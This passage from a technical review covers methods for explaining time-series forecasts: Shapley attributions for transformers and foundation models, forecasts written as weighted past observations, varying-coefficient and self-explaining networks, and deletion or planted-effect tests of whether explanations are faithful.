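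SHAPformer's importance shares were close to the correct ones, although it underestimated the importance of the month. It assigned almost no importance to the noise. Explanations of an ordinary transformer by random sampling did the same, but were less accurate for the past load, the hour and the weekday. However, the correct shares account for the dependence between inputs, as conditional values do, so the test favours methods that also account for it. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations could be valid under other assumptions.

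On real load data from south-west Germany, SHAPformer took 0.6 seconds per explanation, and random sampling took 484. SHAPformer's root mean squared error was 265.9 megawatts, slightly higher than the ordinary transformer's 263.1, and SHAPformer took more than ten times as long to train.

The researchers argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true both to the model and to the data. The explanations do describe forecasts that the network makes. But a network that learns to forecast well from partial inputs will use the available inputs to compensate for the missing ones, so v(S) behaves much like a conditional expectation. Temperature may therefore get credit for information it provides only when the load history is absent, even though that history is always available in daily use.

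An input's contribution can also change with the season. In a forecast for late December, the month strongly lowered the predicted load, while the holiday marker was off on weekdays, which raised it. SHAPformer had apparently learned that low load is normal in December and that an ordinary working day is the exception.

### Explaining foundation models

Many foundation models accept histories of different lengths and any number of covariates, so withholding an input requires no special training. Hertel and colleagues used this flexibility in their 2026 study of Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, a forecaster built on a model pretrained on tables. They divided the past load into four periods: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything older. Adding temperature, solar irradiance and a marker for Sundays and holidays made seven groups with 128 possible subsets,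 few enough to compute every one. An explanation took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and 367 seconds for TabPFN-TS.

The holiday marker accounted for 6.5% of the total absolute contributions in TabPFN-TS and 4.5% in Chronos-2. The difference arose partly because TabPFN-TS used the marker to predict lower load on Sundays and a recovery on Mondays, while Chronos-2 mostly inferred the weekly pattern from past load. Both models had access to this pattern through both the marker and past load, so a smaller contribution from the marker does not mean that a model ignored Sundays.

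Contributions for individual days show that inputs can push a forecast in opposite directions. On 1 May 2025, a public holiday, the marker lowered Chronos-2's forecast. On 2 May, the marker raised the forecast, while the previous day's low load lowered it. The marker in effect indicated that the drop was temporary. After the Christmas break, the same correction was too weak. On 7 January, the first working day, the previous day's load lowered the forecast, and the forecast was too low. By 8 January, the model's input included a normal working day, and the forecast was more accurate.

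These patterns make sense, but they can't be checked against the correct contributions, which are unknown for real data. The method may also understate the covariates' contributions. When all of the load history is missing, a foundation model has little from which to infer the effect of temperature. A given covariate comes before all four load periods in one-fifth of the possible orders, and its added effect in those orders is weak evidence of how the model uses it in practice.

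*On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS-3, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3. It used nine hourly datasets from energy, transport, traffic and water supply, each with a year of test data. The models received the same hours, weekdays and holidays in seven encodings. Three used ordinary codes with a holiday flag. The other four replaced each calendar label with the target's average past value for that label, such as the mean load at 9 a.m. on Mondays.

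For the two encodings with reported contributions, the calendar covariates accounted for 20–34% of the absolute contributions on holidays and at most 14% on other days.

On holidays, TiRex-2's error was 83% higher with its worst covariate encoding than with its best. One encoding used two covariates, one for the weekday pattern and one for the holiday pattern. In a traffic example, the other three models gave more weight to the holiday covariate on a holiday and lowered their forecasts. In TiRex-2, the two covariates' contributions nearly cancelled, and the forecast was too high. An analyst who had combined the covariates into one group would have seen a contribution near zero and missed the conflict.

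An input can contribute a lot to a forecast without making it more accurate. On ordinary days, TimesFM-3 gave the calendar covariates more weight than Chronos-2 did, but its scaled error rose from 0.602 without covariates to 0.633 with the two-covariate encoding. On holidays, the same encoding reduced its error from 2.12 to 1.03. Contributions to the forecast show only how far each input moved it. A payoff based on errors, like the one in TempShap, would distinguish these two cases.

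### Dividing a forecast among past periods

Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, divide a forecast among the training observations instead of the inputs. They write it as a weighted sum of past outcomes:

ŷ = Σ w_i·y_i

A large weight means the model treats current conditions as similar to those in period i. The product w_i·y_i is that period's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the forecast.

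For ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, the weights follow from rearranging the usual formula. If X holds the past inputs, x the current ones, and λ sets the amount of shrinkage, then

w = x·X′·(X·X′ + λI)⁻¹

With one input and one past observation, the weight is x·x₁/(x₁² + λ). Without shrinkage (λ = 0), it is 1 when current conditions match the past ones and −1 when they are exactly opposite. A negative weight reverses the sign of the past outcome, so a fall in inflation during a slump becomes evidence of a rise during a boom.

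In a random forest, a past day gets weight from each tree that puts it in the same group as the new case. If that group contains four past days in one tree and two in another, the day's weight in a two-tree forest is (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.375. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes and cannot exceed the highest outcome in the training data.

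A neural network for regression usually ends in a linear layer. The researchers fit a ridge regression to the signals entering that layer, choose the penalty λ so that the regression reproduces the network's forecasts, and take the weights from the regression. They report a replication accuracy above 99% in every case. The calculation takes less than two seconds on their data, whereas Shapley values for training observations would require refitting the model on many subsets of those observations.

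They applied the method to US inflation, training several models on quarterly data from 1961 to 2019. For the third quarter of 2020, every forecast was below the actual 4.5%, and some were as low as −5%. The models had relied heavily on data from the financial crisis of 2008–09, when oil prices also collapsed. In the boosted-trees model, the 5% of past quarters with the most weight accounted for 49% of the total.

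By early 2021, that share had fallen to 18%, and the boosted trees forecast roughly the historical average of 3.6%, just as inflation was about to reach 4%. Two other models predicted higher inflation. One was a neural network whose structure follows the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and economic slack. It gave its largest weight to the second quarter of 1979, at the start of the second oil crisis. The other, a nonlinear version of ridge regression, drew on both inflation surges of the 1970s, and its forecast was too high. For the 2022 peak, most of the models drew on the 1970s, but ordinary ridge regression did not, and it missed most of the surge.

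In a policy brief on the method, Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel suggest that central banks could use such weights to discuss forecasts as historical analogies. The approach works best with short series, because a few hundred quarters fit on one plot and economists know what happened in most of them. Several years of hourly load data would be much harder to read.

The weights do not show which covariate made two periods similar, but they can add to a what-if response. If raising the temperature changes the weights from w_i to w_i′, the response is

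Δ = Σ (w_i′ − w_i)·y_i

An analyst can then see which past days the estimated effect comes from. If a forest's forecast for 35 °C draws mostly on three days from a single heatwave, its estimate of how such heat affects demand also depends on anything else that was unusual about those days.

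## Can a flexible model be built to report an effect at each time point?

The methods in the last two sections take a finished forecaster and calculate effects afterwards. A designer can instead restrict the form of the forecaster so that every forecast comes with its own coefficients. The basic form is the varying-coefficient model:

y = β₀(s) + Σ β_j(s)·x_j

A varying-coefficient model resembles a linear regression, except that each coefficient is a function of other variables, s, called effect modifiers. Fan and Zhang (1999) credit Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with first fully exploring the idea. If time is the only effect modifier, the model is a regression with time-varying coefficients, as Marcinkevičs and Vogt note in *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020).

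The river example from the second section has this form, because yesterday's flow determines the coefficient of rain. Today's rain does not affect that coefficient, so the coefficient equals the local slope for rain.

Analysts rarely know in advance which variables belong in s. *Adaptive Varying-Coefficient Linear Models* (2000) searches for the weighted sum of candidate variables that works best. Forests and neural networks can search much more widely because they can combine hundreds of candidates nonlinearly.

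### Coefficients from a forest

Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, keeps the regression and lets a forest F set its coefficients:

y(t) = X(t)·β(t) + ε(t), with β(t) = F(S(t))

X holds a constant and a few regressors. S holds a large set of state variables that might influence the coefficients, usually including the date and the regressors. Each tree fits a small regression to each group of observations, whereas an ordinary regression tree returns only the group's average. To split a group, the algorithm draws a random selection of state variables, tries different thresholds, fits a regression on each side and keeps the split with the smallest total error. A ridge penalty keeps the coefficients small, and each regression also gives some weight to neighbouring quarters, which smooths the coefficients over time. The forest averages the coefficients over all its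 trees.

If a central bank adopts an inflation target, a tree could split first on the adoption date and then, for the earlier years only, on whether the economy was running above or below capacity. The same method can produce a sudden break, a threshold or a gradual drift, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them beforehand.

Goulet Coulombe tested the method on US quarterly data, with forecasts for 2003 to 2014. One version predicted unemployment from its last two values, a summary of current activity, and a summary of forward-looking indicators such as building permits and interest-rate spreads. Its errors were 25–30% smaller than those of an autoregression, and it predicted the steep rise in unemployment of 2008 one quarter ahead. The coefficient on the forward-looking indicators nearly doubled around recessions, so a constant coefficient would be too large in calm periods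 and too small in a downturn.

For inflation, a plain forest did slightly better, with errors 12–15% below the autoregression's. The coefficients also help explain this result, since those on past inflation had fallen close to zero by the test period, so the linear part could add little.

Goulet Coulombe argues that because F stays fixed after training, a changing coefficient is not necessarily evidence that the economy works differently, though a change in F could be.

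### Coefficients from a neural network

A neural network can replace the forest. In the most restricted case, its only input is the date. In *Neural Network-Based Estimation of Time-Dependent Parameters in AR(p) Processes*, Kopeć, Przybyłowicz and Wiącek (2026) train such a network to output the constant and coefficients of an autoregression.

At the other extreme, the network receives every input and returns a coefficient for each one:

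ŷ = Σ θ_j(x)·x_j

Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe this design, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, as a self-explaining neural network. *DANLIP* (Ozyegen, Wang and Cevik, 2023) adapts it to forecasts that include a range. The network predicts a mean and a standard deviation from weighted inputs, so a user can also see which covariates make the forecast more uncertain.

The hierarchical neural additive model (HNAM) applies the idea to retail demand. Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, ask the user to put the known-future covariates in order, for example weekday, price, promotion, holiday. In simplified form, the forecast is

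ŷ = level + Σ β_i(history, c₁, …, c_i)·c_i

The model projects the level from past data. Each covariate's coefficient can depend only on that covariate and those before it in the order. If the weekday is placed before the promotion, for example, the promotion's coefficient can depend on the weekday, but not the other way round. The user sees the level as a line and the amount each covariate adds to or subtracts from the forecast as a coloured bar.

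Feddersen and Cleophas compared HNAM's daily forecasts, up to two weeks ahead, with those of three statistical methods and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a flexible network from 2021.

| Data | Number of series | HNAM error | TFT error | Series on which HNAM ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 221 | 0.297 | 0.310 | 76.5% |
| Medium-sized retailer | 193 | 0.414 | 0.407 | 47.2% |
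| Favorita, a grocery chain | 287 | 0.202 | 0.191 | 29.6% |

The errors are symmetric percentage errors, and the ranks are based on squared error. Both networks were clearly more accurate than the statistical methods, and HNAM took at most about half as long to train as TFT. However, the researchers selected products with high and steady sales and did little tuning of either network, so the comparison doesn't show which network would be more accurate on harder series or with more tuning.

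DCIts (Deep Convolutional Interpreter for Time Series) gives a more detailed breakdown. Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, predict the next value of every series n from the recent values of all series i:

x̂_n(t+1) = Σ_i Σ_ℓ α_{n,i,ℓ}(t)·x_i(t+1−ℓ)

For each forecast, the network outputs a table of coefficients α, with one entry for each source series at each lag ℓ. Each entry is the product of a number between 0 and 1, which screens out irrelevant entries, and a number that gives the sign and size. An optional extension adds a constant for each target and separate coefficients for squares, cubes and higher powers. The design uses only past values, so it cannot use known-future covariates.

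Barić and Horvatić used eight artificial datasets, because the correct coefficients are unknown in real data. On seven of them, DCIts had a lower squared error than a multi-variable LSTM from 2019. The most difficult dataset switches between two regimes. In one regime, the second series follows the first with a coefficient of 0.8, and in the other it follows the fourth with a coefficient of 0.667. DCIts recovered 0.796 and 0.666, each in the right regime. This is good evidence that the method can find a changing relation, but little evidence of its accuracy against current forecasters. In a noisier version of another dataset, even an older attention network, DA-RNN, had a lower error than DCIts.

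### Additive curves and attention weights

Some designs add up separate pieces of the forecast instead. NBEATSx, the electricity-price model that Olivares and colleagues introduced in 2021, has an interpretable version of the form

ŷ(t+h) = trend(h) + seasonality(h) + Σ θ_i·x_i(t+h)

A network computes the coefficients θ from the recent history and the covariates. Each covariate has a single coefficient for the whole forecast period, so the effect of expected wind generation can differ between two days' forecasts but not between the hours of one forecast. Olivares and colleagues reported errors nearly 20% below those of the original N-BEATS, which takes no covariates, and up to 5% below those of specialised methods for forecasting electricity prices.

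GATSM (Generalized Additive Time Series Model) uses a fixed curve for each input and changes the weight of each time step. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, build the prediction at time t as

ŷ(t) = Σ_u Σ_m a_m(t,u)·g_m(x_m(u))

where u runs over the time steps up to t, g_m is the curve for input m, and a_m(t,u) combines attention weights with a learned multiplier. The user can plot the curve, the importance of each past step, and the product of the two, which is the input's contribution at that time. If an input's value stays the same but its contribution changes, the attention weights must have changed.

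On eight real datasets, GATSM had the best average rank of 16 models, 3.4 against 4.1 for a transformer. But the transformer did better than GATSM on all four datasets with strong patterns over time. In predicting air quality, for example, the transformer explained 71% of the variance and GATSM 58%. GATSM did best on two small datasets, and on one of these a plain linear model was almost as good, explaining 48.2% of the variance against GATSM's 49.3%. Several of the tasks were classification, such as recognising abnormal heartbeats, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

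Attention designs from before 2025 mostly give importance without a sign. The multi-variable LSTM of Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) keeps a separate internal state for each variable, makes a forecast μ_n from each one, and averages them:

ŷ = Σ π_n·μ_n

The weights π_n are positive and add up to 1. If the temperature state predicts a demand of 44 with weight 0.7 and the load state predicts 40 with weight 0.3, the forecast is 42.8. The 0.7 shows how much the model relied on the temperature state, but not whether warmer weather raises demand, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. On the artificial data above, this LSTM was usually less accurate than DCIts, although an earlier benchmark by the DCIts researchers and colleagues had rated it the best of four interpretable networks.

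TFT also has weights that are positive and add up to 1, but it applies them earlier. At each time step it forms Σ v_j(t)·ξ_j(t), where ξ_j is an internal representation of input j, and passes the result through more nonlinear layers. The v_j therefore don't multiply the inputs directly, and they can't show whether an input raised the forecast. Ozyegen and colleagues make the same distinction between TFT's importance scores and their own signed contributions. The original TFT paper reported that TFT was more accurate than several popular networks of the time, and TFT was the more accurate model on two of the three retail datasets above. Whether attention weights reflect what a model actually uses is a separate question.

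### Is the coefficient an effect?

A generated coefficient can change with its own input. Take the model ŷ = β(x)·x with β(x) = x, which is simply x². At x = 3, the coefficient is 3 but the local slope is 6, because raising x also raises its coefficient. With several inputs, the slope is

∂ŷ/∂x_k = β_k + ∂β₀/∂x_k + Σ_j x_j·∂β_j/∂x_k

The extra terms can be much larger than the coefficient. In the smooth version of the river model, yesterday's flow has a coefficient of 0.5, but it also determines the coefficient of rain. At a flow of 10, the rain coefficient rises by 0.15 per unit of flow. With 20 mm of rain, the slope for yesterday's flow is therefore 0.5 + 20 × 0.15 = 3.5.

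A coefficient can even have the opposite sign to the slope. Barić and Horvatić test the cubic extension of DCIts on a series that follows −2.75x + 3.75x³, where x is the series' value three steps earlier. If the model had to express this with a single coefficient, it would be −2.75 + 3.75x². At x = 0.6, that coefficient is −1.4, but the slope is +1.3, so a reader would wrongly conclude from the coefficient that increasing x lowers the forecast. With the extension switched on, the model recovered the linear and cubic coefficients almost exactly, and an analyst could calculate the correct slope from them.

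β(x)·x is better understood as the input's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The coefficient β(x) is that contribution divided by the input, so it depends on where zero falls on the input's scale. The table shows this for working days in the demand example, with the intercept fixed at 40.

| Temperature | Forecast | Local slope | Coefficient, temperature in °C | Coefficient, degrees above 18 °C |
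|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 44.0 | −0.4 | +0.80 | −0.31 |
| 12 °C | 41.2 | −0.4 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| 26 °C | 42.4 | +0.6 | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| 30 °C | 44.8 | +0.6 | +0.16 | +0.40 |

With temperature in Celsius, the coefficient is positive even on cold days, when warmer weather lowers demand. At 0 °C, the forecast should be 46, but no coefficient can add the missing 6 units, because the coefficient is multiplied by a temperature of zero. Measuring temperature from 18 °C instead gives coefficients with the right signs, but they still don't equal the slopes.

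Feddersen and Cleophas found this problem in practice. In one retail series, a day without a promotion fell between several promotion days, and sales stayed high. TFT predicted the high sales. HNAM could not attribute any carryover to the promotion because the promotion marker was zero that day, which forced its contribution to zero. They suggest adding shifted copies of the covariate to capture delayed effects.

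The macroeconomic forest comes closer to reporting slopes. Its coefficients are constant within each group of observations and change only when a state variable crosses a threshold, so between thresholds a regressor's coefficient is exactly the model's local slope. If the target is x², the forest fits a line with a negative intercept to a group of observations with x between 2 and 4, so the coefficient near x = 3 is about 6, the slope of x² there, instead of 3. A larger change in x may cross thresholds and shift both the intercept and the coefficients, and then only a what-if response gives the full effect.

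### Many sets of coefficients for one forecast

Suppose the forecast is x₁·x₂ and both inputs are 3. The forecast of 9 could come from coefficients of 3 and 0 on the first and second inputs, or 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5, or 10 and −7. For any c, adding c·x₂ to the first coefficient and subtracting c·x₁ from the second leaves every forecast the same, so we can't determine which set is right from more data or a better accuracy score.

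In the macroeconomic forest, a variable's effect can also be split between its coefficient and the intercept, which is a forest of all the state variables. A plain random forest is the special case with only an intercept. Goulet Coulombe sees the flexible intercept as an advantage because it can make up for minor variables that the regression leaves out. But if a regressor is also a state variable, the intercept can absorb part of its effect, and the coefficient then understates the total.

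The opposite happened in the switching dataset for DCIts. The first series moves between constant levels of 0.2 and 0.7, and its true lag coefficients are all zero. DCIts kept the constant at about 0.2 in both regimes and, in the high regime, assigned a coefficient of 0.49 to the previous value. With a previous value near 0.7, this adds about 0.34, or two-thirds of the 0.5 difference between the levels. A user would wrongly conclude that the series had begun to depend on its own past. Here the data contained some evidence against that conclusion, because random noise in one step did not carry over to the next, but the network still learned the wrong coefficient.

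Covariates that move together cause a similar problem even in an ordinary regression. Feddersen and Cleophas give the example of a product whose price changes only during promotions. The model may attribute the average increase in sales to the promotion. A smaller price cut than usual then appears to reduce sales, because its estimated effect offsets the promotion's overstated contribution.

### How a design chooses one answer

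HNAM divides a shared effect between covariates according to their order. In the previous section's example, the forecast for a hot working day is 4.8 units above that for a mild weekend day, and half of the difference requires both the heat and the working day. If day type comes first, temperature gets all 4.8 units. If temperature comes first, each gets 2.4. The Shapley values, 3.6 for temperature and 1.2 for day type, are the averages over the two orders.

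Feddersen and Cleophas recommend putting the most frequent covariates first, to limit the number of interactions. This is a sensible way to keep the display simple, but it doesn't justify attributing the interaction to the later covariate. Two planners who choose different orders could get the same forecasts but different promotion effects.

**Penalties** in the training loss favor some coefficients over others. A ridge penalty favors small ones. For x₁·x₂ with both inputs at 3, the smallest pair of coefficients that gives 9 is 1.5 and 1.5, which splits the 9 equally between the inputs. But if the analyst records the first input in units a tenth of the size, its value becomes 30, and the smallest pair attributes 99% of the 9 to it. Inputs therefore need a common scale, and the reported effects depend on which scale the analyst chooses.

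A smoothness penalty discourages coefficients that change quickly. Suppose a model's forecast includes the product x₁x₂, where x₁ follows the seasons and x₂ changes every hour. The product can be treated as an effect of x₂ with coefficient x₁, which changes slowly, or as an effect of x₁ with coefficient x₂, which jumps every hour. The forecasts are identical, but the penalty favours the first description, in which the effect of x₂ varies with the season. Many analysts would find this description natural.

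Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's penalty aims directly at the slope. For a network that uses the raw inputs, Marcinkevičs and Vogt's formula for the training objective reduces to

forecast loss + λ·‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

The second term is the distance between the coefficients and the true slopes, and λ sets its weight. Without an intercept, however, matching the slopes can conflict with forecasting accurately. At x = 3, fitting x² requires a coefficient of 3, but matching the slope requires 6. For x₁·x₂ with both inputs at 3, the slopes are 3 and 3, but using them as coefficients would give 18 instead of 9. The closest pair that gives the right forecast is again 1.5 and 1.5. A larger λ brings the coefficients and slopes together partly by making the model more linear, which can reduce accuracy. A varying intercept would remove the conflict, since x² at x = 3 equals 6·3 − 9. Wildi and Hadji Misheva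 calculate this same decomposition after training.

The cleanest solution is to restrict the state variables. If neither the coefficients nor the intercept can depend on any of the inputs that the coefficients multiply, the extra terms in the slope formula disappear and each coefficient equals the model's slope. The coefficients are also unique if the inputs vary enough, and independently enough of one another, at each value of the state variables. The network of Kopeć and colleagues meets the first condition because its coefficients depend only on the date.

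However, the model may have the wrong form. A coefficient that depends only on time can grow even though the true relation is a fixed curve, as in the third section's opening example. Leaving x out of the state variables makes the coefficient easy to interpret, but it also prevents the model from learning that the effect depends on x.

### Transparent design or later explanation?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Marcinkevičs and Vogt summarise her argument that a later explanation may not reflect how the model works, and that in many datasets there may be no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They cite a pneumonia-risk model by Caruana and co-authors, which added up curves for single inputs and pairs of inputs. It was about as accurate as less transparent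 methods, and its curves revealed a confounded relation in the hospital data.

GATSM shows the same benefit in a time series. Its curve for sulphur dioxide implied that particulate pollution falls once sulphur dioxide passes a certain level, which contradicts what is known about air quality. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too few such cases or failed to capture an interaction. The problem is visible in the curve, but an accuracy score would not have revealed it.

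Built-in contributions are also fast to compute and exact. The model produces them along with the forecast, and they add up to it. This avoids sampling thousands of input combinations, some of which are impossible.

The criticism that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful applies most clearly to surrogate models, which approximate a black box with something simpler. A what-if response is the difference between two of the model's own forecasts, so it involves no approximation. It often answers a planner's question more directly than a built-in coefficient, which may have the wrong sign for that purpose. Analysts can also calculate what-if responses for transparent models, which is worth doing wherever a coefficient can depend on its own input.

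The transparency of these designs is also debatable. Marcinkevičs and Vogt say that without further restrictions, the self-explaining form is no more interpretable than an ordinary network. Feddersen and Cleophas acknowledge that the layers that produce HNAM's coefficients remain opaque. Marcinkevičs and Vogt also cite Zachary Lipton's point that a linear model with very many inputs is not inherently easier to understand than a compact network. DCIts outputs 250 coefficients per time step for five series and ten lags, and would output 420,000 for 50 series and a week of hourly lags.

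Few studies have tested whether planners make better decisions with such models. Feddersen and Cleophas cited a 2022 case study by Vössing and co-authors in which people adjusted forecasts more successfully when the interface listed the covariates behind them. But Feddersen and Cleophas knew of no study that compared analysts using a black box with analysts using a forecast composed of separate effects, and called for one.

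The evidence on accuracy supports a modest version of Rudin's claim. Transparent designs matched or beat black boxes on some datasets but were less accurate on others, including all four of GATSM's datasets with strong patterns over time. None of these comparisons includes a pretrained forecaster such as Chronos-2. A company that switched from a pretrained forecaster to a transparent design would also have to train the new model on its own data, which may be impractical for a new product or a newly installed meter with little history.

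## How can an explanation be checked against the model?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the forecaster uses its inputs, even if the forecaster is wrong about the world. In the first section's shop example, an explanation that reports a positive price effect is faithful to the model, even though higher prices do not attract customers. Similarly, Kechyn (2026) explains in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* that a large contribution from the promotion marker in a grocery forecaster means that the model relies on the marker, not that promotions raise sales.

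Checks against the model matter for rankings, contributions and attention weights, which reduce the results of many possible input changes to one number per input. A what-if response doesn't need checking, because it is the difference between two of the model's own forecasts.

### Planting a known effect

Nobody knows the correct explanation for real data, so researchers often create data with a known rule. Suppose daily sales are random noise, and from January to June a promotion adds 2 units three days later. If a network has learned this rule, its explanation should show an effect only for the promotion, only at a lag of three days, and only in those six months.

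In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran such tests on 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 variables over 50 time steps. They made the datasets by combining ten layouts of informative cells with seven kinds of background series. In most layouts, they added 1 to the informative cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, and a network had to tell the classes apart. They compared ten explanation methods on four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention to its inputs, a convolutional network and a transformer. The methods included computing slopes, removing inputs and approximating Shapley values.

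Most explanations were poor, and many were little better than random, even though the reported networks were more than 95% accurate. The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable at those steps. In a demand forecast, this would mean correctly identifying 6 p.m. yesterday as important but marking temperature, price and wind at that hour as important whether or not each one mattered. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of explanation method did. When the researchers gave the same data to an image network, the explanations separated the informative variables from the others. The researchers do not establish why.

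One remedy is to score time steps and variables separately. The method blanks out a whole time step and measures how much the explanation changes. It then does the same for each variable at the important time steps and multiplies the two scores. For slope-based explanations of the convolutional network, this raised a combined score for precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another. These scores are still far from 1, and the explanations take much longer to compute.

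Most of the recent tools for planted tests also concern classification. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a package that generates the series and scores the explanations. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) places the planted feature at a random position in each series, so a network can't use the position as a shortcut.

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for explanations of forecasts. Each of four series has 96 past steps and 24 future ones. In about half of the cases, the past contains a planted event that affects the future: a short pulse, a pulse with a noisier copy elsewhere (a decoy), or a gradual ramp. Each score below is the chance that an explanation ranks a random planted cell above a random other cell, so random guessing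 scores 0.5.

| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast, the researchers' own design | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| PatchDecomp, which adds up contributions from short segments | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Replacing one segment at a time | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Local slopes | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Attention and selection weights of TFT | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

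Integrated gradients average the slope of the model's output along a straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs, then multiply it by the distance between them. Simple methods did much better in this test than in the 2020 tests, at least on pulses. But the planted events lie in each series' own past, so the test does not show whether a method can correctly attribute a forecast to a separate covariate such as temperature.

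The test also gives IB-Forecast an advantage, because the generated data have the same components that the model uses: a level, a daily cycle and a few important deviations. With a weaker penalty on using more inputs, IB-Forecast favoured the decoy, and its score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. The main comparison used that weaker penalty for the real datasets, although other settings differed too.

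A more basic limitation of planted tests is that the planted rule describes the data, and the network may have learned something else. Zheng and colleagues say PatchDecomp lost accuracy on the decoy task because its forecaster used the decoy. If so, an explanation that highlights the decoy is faithful to the model, but the test penalises it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the correct importance of an input through interventions, though only for classifiers.

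Results can also depend on the shape of the planted pattern. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) warn that their test may favour their method because both use groups of variables over segments of time. When Zhao and colleagues tested that method on two isolated effects centred on steps 9 and 17, it placed them at 13.0 and 11.5.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test needs no planted rule, so it works on real data:

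1. Rank the inputs by their claimed importance.
2. Replace the top 10% with a neutral value, usually the training mean, and run the forecaster again.
3. Record how much the forecast changes or how much its error grows.
4. Continue in steps of 10% until no inputs are left.
5. Repeat with a random order and compare the two curves.

If an explanation ranks the inputs faithfully, replacing the highest-ranked inputs with neutral values first should make the forecast worse sooner than replacing inputs in random order. An insertion test reverses this process, starting with neutral values and restoring the highest-ranked inputs first.

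Kechyn applied both tests to 30 randomly chosen grocery series. The average gap between the claimed and random orders was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, and both gaps were statistically significant. But the standard deviations across series were 0.24 and 0.44, so the ranking for any one product could be much better or worse than average. The ranking also depended on a random sample used by a SHAP method. The tests therefore seem to support the SHAP scores for individual time steps more than the grouped contributions that Kechyn recommends.

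Replacing single values in a time series creates inputs that the model has never seen. Suppose a network forecasts demand from the last three hourly temperatures, with T3 the latest:

ŷ = 40 + 0.4·max(0, 15 − T3) + 3·max(0, |T2 − T1| − 5)

The last term is an accident of training. Temperatures in the data never change by more than 5 °C in an hour, so this term is always zero in real use and T1 has no effect. Suppose the forecast for a night at a steady 3 °C is 44.8 and is exactly right. Replacing T3 with the training mean of 10 °C lowers the forecast to 42, an error of 2.8. Replacing T1 with the same mean creates a jump of 7 °C and raises the forecast to 50.8, an error of 6. The test therefore ranks T1 above T3, even though T3 determines the forecast.

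García-García and colleagues describe the same problem in economic data, where shuffling or adding noise to single values breaks the link between neighbouring periods. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that a plain deletion test sometimes rated completely random explanations above correct ones.

A low score doesn't always mean that an explanation is wrong. In a 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues scored explanations by measuring how much a forecast changed when they deleted the top-ranked inputs, then subtracting the change when they kept only those inputs. The explanation of DLinear, a linear forecaster, is exact because its weights are known, but it scored only 0.39 on one dataset of electricity-transformer readings, compared with 0.84 on weather data. DLinear's forecast depends on many inputs, so no small group of them can reproduce it.

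### Making deletion more realistic

**Conditional replacement** predicts each deleted value from the remaining inputs. In the temperature example, it would replace either T1 or T3 with about 3 °C, and the forecast would stay at 44.8. This removes the false effect of T1 but hides the real effect of T3. The analyst also needs a second model to predict the deleted values.

The choice of replacement can reverse a comparison, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' Shapley ranking. The predicted values can also be inaccurate. On one of the researchers' three datasets, these values were less accurate than plain means for 22 of the 72 sets of deleted cells checked.

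**Retraining** lets the network adapt to the missing inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large image collection, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on the altered images reached 63.5%, so those images still held enough usable information to avoid most of the original drop.

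In a smaller test, only 4 of the 16 inputs were useful. The 12 useless ones were deleted first, so accuracy should not have changed until 75% of the inputs were gone. Accuracy fell quickly when the model was not retrained, but held steady when it was.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Comparing four explanation methods at five deletion levels, with five networks for each combination, requires 100 training runs. Retraining also tests new networks instead of the original. In the temperature example, a network retrained without T3 would use T2 and lose almost no accuracy, although the original network depends entirely on T3. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the information left in the altered data determines the accuracy a retrained model can reach.

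Deletions can even reveal the missing values. If an explanation always marks promotion days as important, the retrained network can infer from the gaps when the promotions took place. F-Fidelity avoids this by briefly training the network on inputs with random gaps, then deleting no larger a share of the input in the test. One such round serves every explanation method, so F-Fidelity needs much less computation than ROAR. In tests on image, text and time-series classification, it was better than earlier measures at ranking explanations that the researchers had degraded by known amounts. Because of the extra training, however, it still tests an altered copy of the forecaster.

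**Withholding inputs**, as Hertel and colleagues did with foundation models, doesn't require inventing values or retraining the model. But the model can use T2 in place of a missing T3, so this test can also hide the effect of T3.

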